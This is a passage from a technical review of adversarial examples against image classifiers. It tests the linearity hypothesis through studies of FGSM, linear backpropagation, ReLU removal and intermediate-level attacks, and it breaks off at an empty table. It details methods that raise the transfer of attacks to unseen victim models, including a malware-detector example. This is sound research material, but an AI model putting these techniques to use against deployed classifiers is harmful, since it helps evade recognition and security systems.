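| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 (preprocessed) | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF network still made many errors, but its confidence fell from 60.6% on clean digits to almost zero. Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted the ten logits of a maxout network as they moved one image of a 4 along its FGSM direction. The logits were visibly piecewise linear, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. At least along that line, the misclassified images form a long continuous stretch rather than small scattered pockets.

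Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) ran a wider search of this kind in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. If the loss is nearly linear, an attacker doesn't need to follow the gradient exactly. Suppose a step along the gradient flips the label with only a fifth of the L2 budget. Any perturbation that uses the whole budget should then succeed if its cosine with the gradient is at least 0.2, and up to 1/0.2² = 25 such perturbations can be at right angles to one another.

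On a small fully connected MNIST network, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perpendicular perturbations that fooled the source model, 25 of which also fooled a deeper victim. Random mixtures of these perturbations fooled the source 99% of the time and the victim 89%. When the source and victim were both convolutional networks, the averages fell to 15 and 2. They took these results as further evidence that networks are overly linear. But the perturbations had an L2 norm of 5, equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by about 0.18. The results again require only that the gradient remains a useful direction, not that the slope stays constant.

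### A linear version of the matching attack

Sabour and colleagues tested near-linearity more directly, using their attack that gives one photograph the hidden values of another. They replaced the hidden layer with its linear approximation at the clean image and solved

minimize ‖h(x) + Jₕr − h(xₜ)‖₂² subject to ‖r‖∞ < ε,

where Jₕ is the matrix ∂h/∂x at the clean image. They then passed the resulting image through the real network. If h were nearly linear within the budget, this attack would find almost the same images as the original one.

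At CaffeNet's last hidden layer, the linear version of the attack never reduced the distance to the target below about 80% of its starting value, while the original attack reduced it to 32% at a perturbation budget of only 5/255. This is evidence against the network being nearly linear within the budget, but not against it being piecewise linear, which CaffeNet's ReLU layers are by design.

This test is demanding because the linear approximation has to predict 4,096 hidden values at once, whereas an ordinary attack only has to push one logit above another. The optimizer also relies on the approximation for the full budget without checking it against the real network, so a smaller step might have landed closer to the target. Sabour and colleagues accordingly concluded only that the linearity hypothesis may not explain their own kind of adversarial image, which they had distinguished from images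 made to cause a wrong label.

The overlap in active ReLUs between the clean and altered images is larger in the earlier layers than in the last hidden layer.

| CaffeNet layer | Matching attack | Loss-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolution | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolution | 33% | 70% |
| Last hidden layer | 12% | 39% |

Both attacks leave most of the first layer's active units unchanged, but the differences build up with depth and are greatest in the upper layers, where later experiments remove ReLUs. Even the loss-based attack ends in a different linear region from the clean image.

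### What random weights would predict

A simple calculation gives some theoretical support for near-linearity close to the input. If a ReLU has random Gaussian weights and no constant term, the chance that it switches when the image changes from x to x + r is θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two images as vectors. Suppose the pixel values are centred on zero with a typical size of 0.25, and the perturbation changes each by 8/255 in a direction unrelated to the image. The angle is then about 7 degrees, so about 4% of the ReLUs switch. The ReLUs that switch have inputs close to zero, so each causes only a small error in the linear approximation. Further wide random layers slightly reduce the angle.

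A wide random network is therefore nearly linear under a perturbation chosen without regard to its weights. But an attacker uses the weights, and training makes them far from random. CaffeNet matches the calculation only near the input, where the loss-based attack changes few of the active units.

### Counting the linear pieces

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents a method for exactly locating every point where a ReLU switches on or off along a straight line between two images. Along this line, the input to each first-layer ReLU changes at a constant rate, so the point where it crosses zero is easy to calculate. These crossings divide the line into pieces. Within each piece, the inputs to the next layer also change at a constant rate, so the same calculation can be repeated layer by layer.

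The line from (0.6, 0.4) to the FGSM image (0.45, 0.55) passes through two linear pieces of the toy network, because the second unit's input rises from −0.2 to 0.1 and crosses zero two thirds of the way along. The first unit's input stays positive throughout.

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared lines towards FGSM images with lines towards random perturbations of the same size. For each line, they measured the density of pieces, which is the number of pieces divided by the line's length. In an example on their poster, a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird, the density is 213 towards the FGSM image, which the network labels "cat", and 129 in a random direction.

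They repeated the comparison on networks trained to resist attack. PGD training uses adversarial images made with PGD, while DiffAI training uses mathematical bounds on how far the output can move. The first two columns give the median ratio of FGSM density to random density. The last two give the median ratio of an ordinary network's density to the robust network's, both measured in the FGSM direction.

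| Training | FGSM ÷ random, MNIST | FGSM ÷ random, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary ÷ robust, MNIST | Ordinary ÷ robust, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 1.78 | – | – |
| PGD | 1.22 | 1.84 | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| DiffAI | 0.98 | 1.67 | 3.05 | 3.37 |

In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the FGSM direction crosses 78% more linear regions per unit of distance than a random direction. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that adversarial examples lie in unusually nonlinear directions. They argue that this falsifies what they take to be the basic assumption of the linearity hypothesis, that a clean image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region.

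The count rules out exact linearity between the two images. But Goodfellow and colleagues had already described the logits along an FGSM direction as piecewise linear, so their argument never depended on a single linear region. The higher density may also be a side effect of a successful attack. FGSM makes the effects of many pixel changes add up, so the hidden units' inputs move further and more of them cross zero. In the toy network, raising both pixels by 0.15 leaves the second unit's input unchanged, while an FGSM step of the same size changes it by 0.3 and switches the unit on.

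Sotoudeh and Thakur recognized that the hypothesis does not need exact linearity, since many pieces with nearly the same slope would be enough. They therefore compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient on each piece of the line, weighting longer pieces more. The average error was above 250%. This objection is more serious because it concerns near-linearity within the budget.

A weaker version of the premise could still hold. When the second unit of the toy network switches on, the gradient of the logit gap changes from (1, −0.5) to (3, −2.5). The difference is about 250% of the first gradient's length, but the signs are the same, so FGSM would choose the same perturbation. The error also depends on whether one measures the gradient of the logits or of the loss, which FGSM uses. In a two-class model with exactly linear logits, the loss gradient is proportional to the probability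 of the wrong class, so it becomes fifty times larger as that probability rises from 1% to 50%. Comparing gradient signs or angles would better test whether the original direction remains useful.

The results for robust networks complicate the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear". DiffAI-trained networks have only about a third as many linear pieces as ordinary ones, yet they resist attack better. Linearity makes attacks easy to compute and lets small effects add up, but the size of the weights determines how much those effects change the score. A linear function that is nearly flat therefore changes little under any small perturbation. PGD-trained networks are less consistent, with fewer pieces than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 but slightly more on MNIST.

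### Adversarial examples inside one linear region

Tramèr and colleagues also tried an attack that never leaves the clean image's linear region. No ReLU switches within that region, so the network is exactly linear and standard optimization can find an adversarial example whenever one exists. One existed for 93% of the test images in their small MNIST network, so linear behaviour was enough to produce adversarial examples there.

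However, of these examples that fooled the source model, only 17% also fooled the victim, compared with 95% for the fast gradient method, an L2 version of FGSM. The difference may be largely due to perturbation size, because searching within one region can find smaller perturbations, which may only just cross the source model's decision boundary. Still, the linearity hypothesis is meant to explain both why adversarial examples exist and why they transfer, and this result shows that a network can be exactly linear around an image and have adversarial examples there that mostly don't transfer.

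### Premise 2: different models learn similar weights

If one linear map described a network everywhere, the best perturbation for turning one class into another would be the same for every image. This is only partly true of real networks. For example, the universal perturbations of Mopuri and colleagues changed the labels of many images but far from all.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the linearity hypothesis to explain why a second network often gives an adversarial image the same wrong label as the first. According to the hypothesis, networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier should learn nearly the same weights from different subsets of the data, because learning algorithms generalize.

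To test it, they made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and gave the successful ones to a shallow softmax classifier, which is linear up to its final softmax, and to a shallow RBF network.

| Agreement with maxout's wrong label | Softmax | RBF |
|---|---|---|
| Among all images that fooled maxout | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Among images that fooled both models | 84.6% | 54.3% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives transfer rates of about 65% for softmax and 29% for RBF. The linear model is therefore both easier to fool with maxout's images and more likely to make the same mistake, as the hypothesis predicts.

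The RBF result is harder to interpret. Two models choosing evenly at random among the nine wrong digits would agree 11% of the time, but the RBF network agreed with maxout on 54% of the examples both misclassified, and with softmax on 53.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues infer that the RBF network has a strong linear component, though they accept that their hypothesis does not explain all of the errors that models share. Another possibility is that some digits look alike, so even very different classifiers confuse the same pairs.

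An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues gives some further support. They combined twelve maxout networks, which differed only in their random seeds, into an ensemble. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the images made to fool all twelve networks together and 87.9% of those made to fool just one member. Perturbations designed for one network were thus almost as effective as those designed for the whole group, though transfer is easiest between networks with the same architecture.

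### A direction that every linear classifier shares

Even for linear classifiers, good accuracy does not guarantee that attacks transfer. Suppose one class lies around (1, 1) and the other around (−1, −1). A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has perfect accuracy, as does one that uses only the second. The best attack on the first classifier changes only the first coordinate, so it does not affect the second classifier.

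Moving both coordinates would fool either one. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, prove that such a shared direction always exists for linear classifiers that correctly separate the same two-class training set. It comes from the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training images as far from its boundary as possible. Write the labels as yᵢ = 1 or −1. The weights of this classifier, scaled to length 1, are a sum over the training images,

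w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

Now take any other linear classifier w · x + b that gets every training image right by at least a margin γ. Because Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0, adding b changes nothing, so

w · w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ γ Σ αᵢ > 0.

Moving an image of class y along −yw* therefore lowers its score for the correct class in every such classifier, and a large enough step changes the predicted label.

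The theorem allows the step to be large. For the training image closest to a classifier's boundary, the step must be longer than 1/Σαᵢ, which is the margin of the maximum-margin classifier. If the two classes lie far apart, the shared perturbation will be large and probably visible. An attacker who follows one model's gradient also may not find the shared direction, as the two-coordinate example shows.

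Charles and colleagues extend the result to classifiers trained on separate random samples of the same data. With probability at least 1 − 4/n², where n is the number of images in each sample, some direction works against both classifiers on a large part of both samples. The size of that part depends on the classifiers' confidence and the length of their weight vectors. If each classifier is confidently right on 95% of 50,000 images, the guarantee covers at most 84% of each sample. It covers nothing once the maximum length of the weight vectors times the maximum length of the images exceeds about 94. CIFAR-10 images can have a length of up to 55, so for them the theorem is informative only when the weights are quite small.

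They also prove a version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs whose output weights are all nonnegative. A single direction is adversarial for every such network that classifies the training set correctly, but only for images of one class. The nonnegative weights make the output convex, so once it starts to rise along a line, it never falls. Networks with output weights of both signs don't have this guarantee, so the theorem is far from covering real image classifiers.

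Transfer is also asymmetric in this theory. The shared direction for the ReLU networks always works against linear classifiers, but a direction that works against linear classifiers may fail against ReLU networks. Charles and colleagues suggest that perturbations transfer more easily to models with simpler decision boundaries. The maxout experiment fits this, since the shallow softmax model was easier to attack.

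### When a shared direction survives the hidden layers

Tramèr and colleagues asked when a perturbation that fools linear models will also fool a network. They took the difference between the average images of two classes and shifted each image along it toward the other class, which requires no source model. The results below are for telling 3s from 7s, with perturbations of L2 norm 4.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the shift | Meets the condition |
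|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | No |

The condition in the last column concerns the lower part h, with the cut just before the last layer. Let δₕ be half the difference between the two classes' average hidden values. Tramèr and colleagues split the hidden-layer change into a part along δₕ and a part at right angles to it:

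h(x + r) − h(x) = α δₕ + β δₕ⊥,

where δₕ⊥ has the same length as δₕ. They call h pseudo-linear for this perturbation if the first part is large and the second small. More exactly, let Δ be the cosine between the last layer's weights and δₕ. Their theorem requires Δ to be much larger than the model's error rate, and the average movement towards the other class, measured in units of δₕ, to be at least

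1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) × (the average of |β|).

If the hidden values don't move sideways, they must move at least halfway to the other class's average. When Δ = 0.5, each unit of sideways movement requires one more unit of forward movement.

This condition is much weaker than near-linearity, because only one pixel direction has to keep its meaning in the hidden layer. However, it guarantees only that the perturbation will fool the model with a probability above zero. The condition is also not necessary, since the convolutional network does not satisfy it and still misclassifies 24% of the shifted digits.

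The convolutional network's better resistance matters because most tests of intermediate-level attacks use convolutional networks. A shared linear direction evidently affects such a network, but less than it affects the simpler models. The gap is wider on all ten digits, where a similar shift with ε = 0.3 left a linear model with 2% accuracy and a convolutional network with 66%. Shared directions also occur outside images. On a dataset of Android apps, changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no features lowered accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear malware detector and to 72% for a neural network.

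### A dataset where transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues also built a case in which the second premise is false. Linear and quadratic models both distinguish 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy, and attacks normally transfer between them more than 60% of the time. To prevent this transfer, they changed two central pixels in each digit so that the pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s.

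The product of the two pixels now identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can compute that product, but a linear model cannot, so it continues to use the shape of the digit. Both models remain easy to fool. A standard gradient attack works on the linear model and changing the two pixels works on the quadratic one, but neither attack works on the other model.

Two accurate and vulnerable models can therefore have entirely different weaknesses. The example relies on an artificial shortcut that only one of the models can use, whereas two neural networks would probably both learn it. Still, the example shows that the second premise depends on the data and the models, and that training for the same task does not guarantee it.

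Transfer may not require similar weights. Tramèr and colleagues measured how far an image has to move before each model changes its label. For an MNIST network, the average distance in an adversarial direction was 1.64, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 away from the first's along the same line. A perturbation of length 5 easily crosses both. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap was still only 0.63. Two networks can have boundaries this close whether or not either is linear.

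### Victims with hand-designed features

Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, made FGSM and PGD images on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on classifiers that learn from histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) instead of pixels. HOG is a hand-designed description of an image that counts the directions of edges in small areas. With ε = 4/255, FGSM reduced the classifiers' accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value, depending on the classifier and the HOG settings.

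These reductions probably overstate the effect of the attack. Hsain and colleagues measured accuracy on their training images, so the clean scores include memorization. For one HOG setting, the table compares the clean scores with cross-validation accuracy on held-out images.

| Classifier | Clean, held out | Clean, training images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
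| Kernel SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% |

FGSM appears to cut the kernel SVM's accuracy by more than half, but only to about its accuracy on clean images it has not seen. The nearest-neighbour classifier does slightly better on attacked training images than on clean held-out ones. Any change that stops these models from recognizing a memorized image could have a similar effect, so random noise of the same size would be a useful comparison. The linear SVM provides the best evidence of transfer, because it had memorized almost nothing and FGSM still reduced its accuracy from 42.0% to 27.4%.

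This transfer offers little support for the idea that models share linear weights on pixels, because the SVM is linear in the HOG features, which are a nonlinear function of the image. Hsain and colleagues suggest that FGSM damages edges, which both VGG-16 and the HOG classifiers use. They also found that FGSM did more harm than PGD in all 32 combinations of the four classifiers and eight settings, which they attribute to PGD overfitting the source model. FGSM's larger L2 norm could also contribute, as it may in transfer between neural networks.

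## Tests that make the source model more linear

In 2020, Guo and colleagues made a source model more linear and checked whether adversarial images generated on it fooled other networks more often. This tested whether linearity makes the images transfer, which measuring a network's linearity cannot show.

### Removing ReLUs from the upper layers

The source model was a VGG-19 that classified 93.3% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Guo and colleagues removed all the ReLUs from its last two blocks, which hold eight of the sixteen convolutional layers in a standard VGG-19. They call this linear substitution, or LinS.

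Without ReLUs, the weight matrices above the cut multiply into a single matrix, so the upper part applies the same linear map to the hidden values of every image. This is the strongest of the three senses of "linear" described earlier, but it holds only above the cut, because the lower part keeps its ReLUs. A standard VGG-19 also has max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small patch. If the altered network kept them, even its upper part was not perfectly linear.

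Removing ReLUs changes a network's predictions even though the weights stay the same. Units that used to output zero now output negative values, which the later layers never received during training. In the toy network, the second hidden unit has an input of −0.2 for the "cat" image (0.6, 0.4). Without its ReLU, the unit outputs −0.2 instead of 0, which lowers the "dog" logit from 0.4 to 0 and raises the probability of "cat" from 0.60 to 0.69. Such changes can build up over eight layers, so Guo and colleagues also retrained the altered network and made adversarial images on it at successive stages of the retraining.

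The table gives success rates at a budget of 0.03, on 5,000 test images that every victim had classified correctly before the attack.

| Attack | Victim | Original source | ReLUs removed | Best retraining epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Wide ResNet | 39.5% | 28.7% | 55.4% |
| FGSM | ResNeXt | 42.4% | 31.0% | 57.6% |
| FGSM | DenseNet | 39.9% | 27.4% | 55.5% |
| I-FGSM | Wide ResNet | 64.3% | 76.7% | 91.4% |
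| I-FGSM | ResNeXt | 64.8% | 77.4% | 92.6% |
| I-FGSM | DenseNet | 61.9% | 75.0% | 90.4% |

Without retraining, removing the ReLUs helped I-FGSM by 12 or 13 points but hurt FGSM by 11 or 12. With the best amount of retraining, both attacks transferred much better than they did from the original network. Guo and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between linearity and accuracy. A more linear source gives more transferable directions, but a source that classifies badly has gradients unlike those of accurate victims. Removing more ReLUs therefore does not always help.

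The best epoch is only a reference point, since an attacker would need access to the victim models to find it. But the exact choice was not critical, because the altered network did better than the original after just one epoch. With I-FGSM, transfer peaked around epoch 80, just after a cut in the learning rate, and then declined, which Guo and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The altered network still gave more transferable images than the original after retraining converged, and Guo and colleagues call the linearity hypothesis "partially verified".

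Retraining alone might have improved transfer. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested LGV, an attack that keeps every ReLU, retrains the source model at a high learning rate and attacks the networks collected during retraining. With a ResNet-50 source, LGV lowered the victim models' average accuracy from 87.8% to 74.8%.

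However, retraining can't fully explain why LinS works. Guo and colleagues also trained a VGG-19 from scratch without ReLUs in its last two blocks, and adversarial images made with it transferred better than those made with the ordinary network. But removing ReLUs also makes the network effectively shallower, because consecutive linear layers are equivalent to a single one. A shallower source might transfer better for reasons other than linearity.

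A further experiment is less favourable to the hypothesis. Guo and colleagues froze the lower part and retrained only the linear upper part. Transfer again improved at first, but then declined for longer and ended below that of the original VGG-19. They attributed this to the network's smaller capacity to learn when its lower part cannot adapt. A linear upper part is evidently not enough for good transfer, and some of the lasting benefit in the main experiment may come from retraining the lower part.

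### Linear backpropagation

Guo and colleagues' second method, linear backpropagation (LinBP), requires no retraining. It runs the network forward with all its ReLUs but computes the gradient as if the ReLUs in the upper part were absent.

For the network f(x) = W_dᵀσ(W_{d−1}ᵀ … σ(W₁ᵀx)), the standard gradient is

∇ₓJ = W₁M₁W₂M₂ … W_{d−1}M_{d−1}W_d ∇_f J,

where ∇_f J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. Each M is a mask, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU in that layer whose input is positive and a 0 for every other ReLU. A 0 stops the gradient from passing through that unit. LinBP drops the masks from layer k upwards:

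∇̃ₓJ = W₁M₁ … W_{k−1}M_{k−1}W_kW_{k+1} … W_d ∇_f J.

In the toy network, the standard gradient at the clean image is about (−0.40, 0.20). The second hidden unit is off there, so its mask entry is 0 and it contributes nothing. Dropping the masks treats both units as on and gives about (−1.20, 1.00). The second unit switches on partway through an FGSM step of 0.15, so the gradient without masks includes an effect of that unit that the standard gradient omits.

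On the CIFAR-10 VGG-19, LinBP matched LinS at its best epoch to within about 2 points for all three victims and both attacks. With FGSM, LinBP fooled the wide ResNet 55.6% of the time.

Comparing LinBP with LinS before retraining also shows why FGSM did so badly after the ReLUs were removed. With cross-entropy, ∇_f J is the list of output probabilities with 1 subtracted from the true class's entry. At the clean image, both methods multiply ∇_f J by the same matrices, apart from possible differences in max-pooling, but LinS takes the probabilities from the damaged network and LinBP takes them from the intact one. FGSM's success rate on the wide ResNet was 28.7% with LinS and 55.6% with LinBP, so the damaged predictions caused the drop, not the linear path for the gradient.

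*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* notes that LinBP's forward and backward passes belong to two different functions. The backward pass therefore does not compute the true gradient of either the original network or the linear one.

### Rescaling for residual blocks

Residual networks such as ResNet-50 need an adjustment. A residual block sends its input along two routes, a branch with weights and ReLUs and a direct path called a skip connection, and adds the results:

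z_{i+1} = z_i + W_{i+1}ᵀσ(W_iᵀz_i).

The standard derivative of this block is 1 + W_iM_iW_{i+1}, where the 1 (an identity matrix) comes from the skip connection. In later layers, many ReLUs may be off, so dropping the mask M_i can make the branch's term much larger and leave a smaller share of the gradient on the skip connection. Wu and colleagues had found that doing the opposite improves transfer. Their skip gradient method (SGM) shrinks the branch's term so that a larger share of the gradient passes through the skip connection.

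LinBP therefore rescales the branch and uses

1 + α_iW_iW_{i+1}, with α_i = ‖W_iM_iW_{i+1}‖₂ / ‖W_iW_{i+1}‖₂.

Suppose a block has one input and four inner units, all its weights equal 1, and only one unit is on. The standard derivative is 1 + 1, so half of it comes from the skip connection. Without the mask it is 1 + 4, and the skip connection's share falls to a fifth. Here α is 1/4, which brings that share back to half. In a real block with many inputs, α restores the size of the branch's term but not its direction, so the gradient still differs from the standard one.

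### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Guo and colleagues applied LinBP to the last eight blocks of a ResNet-50 and ran it with 300 steps of I-FGSM. The table shows the average attack success rate over five convolutional victim models at three perturbation budgets.

| Attack | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 63.1% | 38.6% | 22.2% |
| SGM | 81.4% | 52.1% | 32.0% |
| TAP | 94.1% | 64.1% | 33.8% |
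| ILA | 93.2% | 67.8% | 41.0% |
| LinBP | 96.9% | 75.5% | 46.2% |

At a budget of 0.05, LinBP succeeded nearly twice as often as I-FGSM and beat ILA by about 8 points. The comparison was reasonably fair to the other methods, since SGM used its best decay factor and ILA ran for 100 steps, which worked better than its default of ten. Combining LinBP with SGM raised the average success rate at 0.05 to 78.9%, and combining it with ILA also helped.

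Most of the benefit depends on taking many steps. With single-step FGSM, LinBP raised average success at 0.05 only from 36.1% to 39.5%.

LinBP's lead over ILA also depends on the source model and the perturbation budget. With an Inception-v3 source and PGD as the baseline, LinBP had a success rate of 87.3% at 16/255, compared with 79.0% for ILA, but at 4/255 it fell behind, with 19.9% compared with 23.0%. Targeted attacks on ImageNet remained difficult. With a ResNet-50 source at 16/255, LinBP produced the chosen label 6.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for ILA and 0.2% for PGD. With an Inception-v3 source, all three stayed below 0.5%.

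LinBP can also work better than the true gradient on the source model itself. On the CIFAR-10 VGG-19, one FGSM step with a budget of 0.03 fooled the source 66.7% of the time with the true gradient and 92.5% with LinBP. If the loss were linear within the budget, no step could raise it more than the ordinary FGSM step does. Such a large difference is hard to reconcile with the first premise of the hypothesis.

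The results fit the second premise better. The masks describe how the upper part behaves around one image, while LinBP replaces them with one matrix for all images. If that matrix captures something different networks share, removing the masks should improve transfer even though the source is far from linear. But Guo and colleagues did not measure whether the victims' upper parts contain a similar matrix. The masks might instead reflect peculiarities of the source, in which case removing them would reduce overfitting whether or not the victims behave linearly.

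### What the convergence theory proves

Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, analysed why LinBP works well on the source model. They studied a network with one hidden layer, Vσ(Wx), where W and V are independent matrices of random Gaussian weights. They assumed that a best adversarial image x* exists and that the attack searches for it by minimizing

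½‖Vσ(Wx) − Vσ(Wx*)‖².

Averaged over the random weights, and leaving out a positive constant, the two gradients are

LinBP: x − x*,

standard: x − x* + (1/π)(Θx* − (‖x*‖/‖x‖) sin Θ · x),

where Θ is the angle between x and x*. The attack moves against the gradient, so on average LinBP heads straight for x*, while the extra term pulls the standard attack off course. If x and x* have the same length and are at right angles, the standard gradient is about 0.68x − 0.50x*, so the pull towards x* is only half as strong as under LinBP. In that case, half of the hidden units that are on at x* are off at x, and the masks block their contribution.

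The main theorem states that, at every step of the attack, the expected L1 distance to x* is no larger with LinBP than with the standard gradient. It assumes that x* and the starting point are also Gaussian and that the step size is small enough, which is harder to satisfy as the number of steps grows. Real attacks use trained weights, more layers and cross-entropy, and they have no known target x*.

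Li and colleagues also tested whether LinBP converges faster on trained CIFAR-10 networks. With a perturbation budget of 0.05 and five steps of I-FGSM, LinBP raised the success rate on a ResNet-50 from 67.0% to 90.2%, with the images tested on the same network used to make them. The attack normalized the gradients, so larger gradients do not explain the advantage. With 500 steps, the attack succeeded every time with or without LinBP.

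The theorem does not involve a victim model, so it implies nothing directly about transfer. Faster convergence also cannot explain the ImageNet results. After 300 steps, I-FGSM and LinBP both fooled the ResNet-50 source every time, yet their average success rates on the victims at a budget of 0.05 differed by 37 percentage points.

### Linearity or blocked gradients

Dropping the masks makes the backward pass more linear, but it also restores gradient that their zeros had blocked. In *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Tong and He (2023) argue that the blocking itself harms transfer because it weakens the connection between the loss and the gradient at the pixels.

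They tested this on a ResNet-50 by replacing some of the masks' zeros, chosen at random, with ones. With ten steps of MI-FGSM and a budget of 8/255, the average success rate over nine victim models changed as follows:

| Share of zeros replaced | Average success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 26.7% |
| 10% | 28.5% |
| 30% | 31.1% |
| 50% | 32.4% |
| 100% | 32.3% |

The gain levels off at about half, when the backward pass is still far from linear. This suggests that restoring some of the blocked gradient matters more than full linearity, although a partly linear backward pass might give most of the benefit. In the same paper, attacks that used a smooth replacement for the ReLU's derivative transferred better than LinBP attacks, which is also hard to explain by linearity alone.

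Blocked gradients are not a complete explanation either. When Wang and colleagues randomly set half of the gradient entries to zero at one point in the ResNet-50, average success fell by only about 1.5 points. A ReLU's zeros depend on the image and the source model's weights rather than on chance, which may be why removing them helps.

The benefit also varied with the source model. In these tests, LinBP raised the average success rate of MI-FGSM from 26.9% to 35.8% with the ResNet-50 source. With an ImageNet VGG-19, the rate barely changed (20.8% without LinBP and 20.7% with it), although Guo and colleagues had found large gains with a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10.

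### Other sources and other victims

In a 2023 benchmark, Li and colleagues, three of whom had developed LinBP, tested it with ten source models, using each to attack the other nine. The attacks ran for 100 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives the victims' average accuracy for six of the sources, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Source model | I-FGSM | ILA | LinBP |
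|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.8% | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| VGG-19 | 91.2% | 77.2% | 86.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 93.7% | 83.4% | 92.9% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 95.5% | 90.2% | 97.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.3% | 84.1% | 89.1% |
| ViT-B | 90.3% | 77.9% | 91.7% |

LinBP improved on I-FGSM only with the first three source models, which use ReLUs. The other seven, including four vision transformers, use smooth activation functions, and LinBP was slightly worse than I-FGSM with each of them. ILA beat LinBP with all ten.

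Ignoring the derivative of a smooth activation function also makes the backward pass more linear, so if linearity helped in general, it should have helped in these networks too. The results are easier to explain if LinBP works by removing the zeros in the ReLU's derivative. The comparison is imperfect because transformers have other nonlinear parts, such as attention layers.

The pattern changed when Li and colleagues combined LinBP with a stronger baseline, an attack that uses momentum and random changes to the input. With ConvNeXt-B as the source, LinBP lowered average victim accuracy from 33.6% to 18.8%, one of the best results in the benchmark, although this network has no ReLUs. With EfficientNetV2-M, it raised accuracy from 53.0% to 90.1%, making the attack almost useless. Neither explanation predicts such different results from two convolutional networks with smooth activation functions.

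In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, again with a ResNet-50 source, LinBP's published average is 46.6%, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM. These averages exclude the source model.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | 3 convolutional victims | 4 transformers | 5 defences | All 12 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 14.5% | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| ILA | 68.7% | 12.8% | 55.6% | 25.1% | 29.4% | 34.5% |
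| SGM | 73.2% | 18.9% | 64.9% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 42.1% |
| LinBP | 87.7% | 18.9% | 72.1% | 30.7% | 33.2% | 42.1% |

LinBP does better than ILA in this benchmark, whereas ILA did better in the 2023 result with the same type of source model. The difference may be because the benchmark's ten steps are too few for ILA.

LinBP's advantage over MI-FGSM is about 22 points on the convolutional victims, 8 on the transformers and 2 on the defences. If all image classifiers shared one linear component, exploiting it should help almost as much against transformers as against convolutional networks. LinBP therefore seems to exploit something found mostly in convolutional networks.

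SGM has the same overall average as LinBP and does slightly better on transformers, even though it keeps every ReLU mask. Linearity could still be the cause, because skip connections are linear paths and SGM sends a larger share of the gradient through them.

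## Intermediate-level attacks read as more linear attacks

LinBP keeps the upper part of the source model but ignores its ReLUs when computing gradients, while ILA drops the upper part once it has a guide. This resemblance led Guo and colleagues to ask, in the supplement to their 2020 LinBP paper, whether intermediate-level attacks also transfer well because they are more linear. They gave the idea one paragraph and left it to future work to find out whether linearity explains any of the gains.

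### The proposal

An ordinary attack raises a loss that the network computes in four stages:

L(x) = ℓ(s(g(h(x)))).

Here s is the softmax and ℓ the cross-entropy. All four stages are usually nonlinear. ILA instead maximizes

v · (h(x + r) − h(x)),

in which only h is nonlinear. Guo and colleagues describe this as putting the identity, which passes the hidden values on unchanged, in place of the upper layers, and a linear loss in place of the usual one.

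They read the Activation Attack in the same way, except that its loss is quadratic. A little algebra shows how close the two attacks are. Write d for the hidden-layer change and t for the change that would reach the target image's hidden values exactly. Minimizing half the squared distance to the target is then the same as maximizing

t · d − ½‖d‖².

The first term is ILA's score with t as the guide. The second penalizes large changes, so the total is highest when d equals t. ILA has no such penalty, so its score keeps rising as long as the hidden values move along the guide.

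TAP fits the proposal less well, because it also keeps the ordinary loss, with all the ReLUs of the upper part.

### Three gradients through the same lower part

By the chain rule, each of these attacks computes a pixel gradient of the form

(∂h/∂x)ᵀu.

They differ only in the vector u that they send back through the lower part. In the table, k is the first layer above the cut, and the weights W, the masks M and ∇_f J are defined as in the LinBP formulas.

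| Attack | Vector u at the cut | What changes it during the attack |
|---|---|---|
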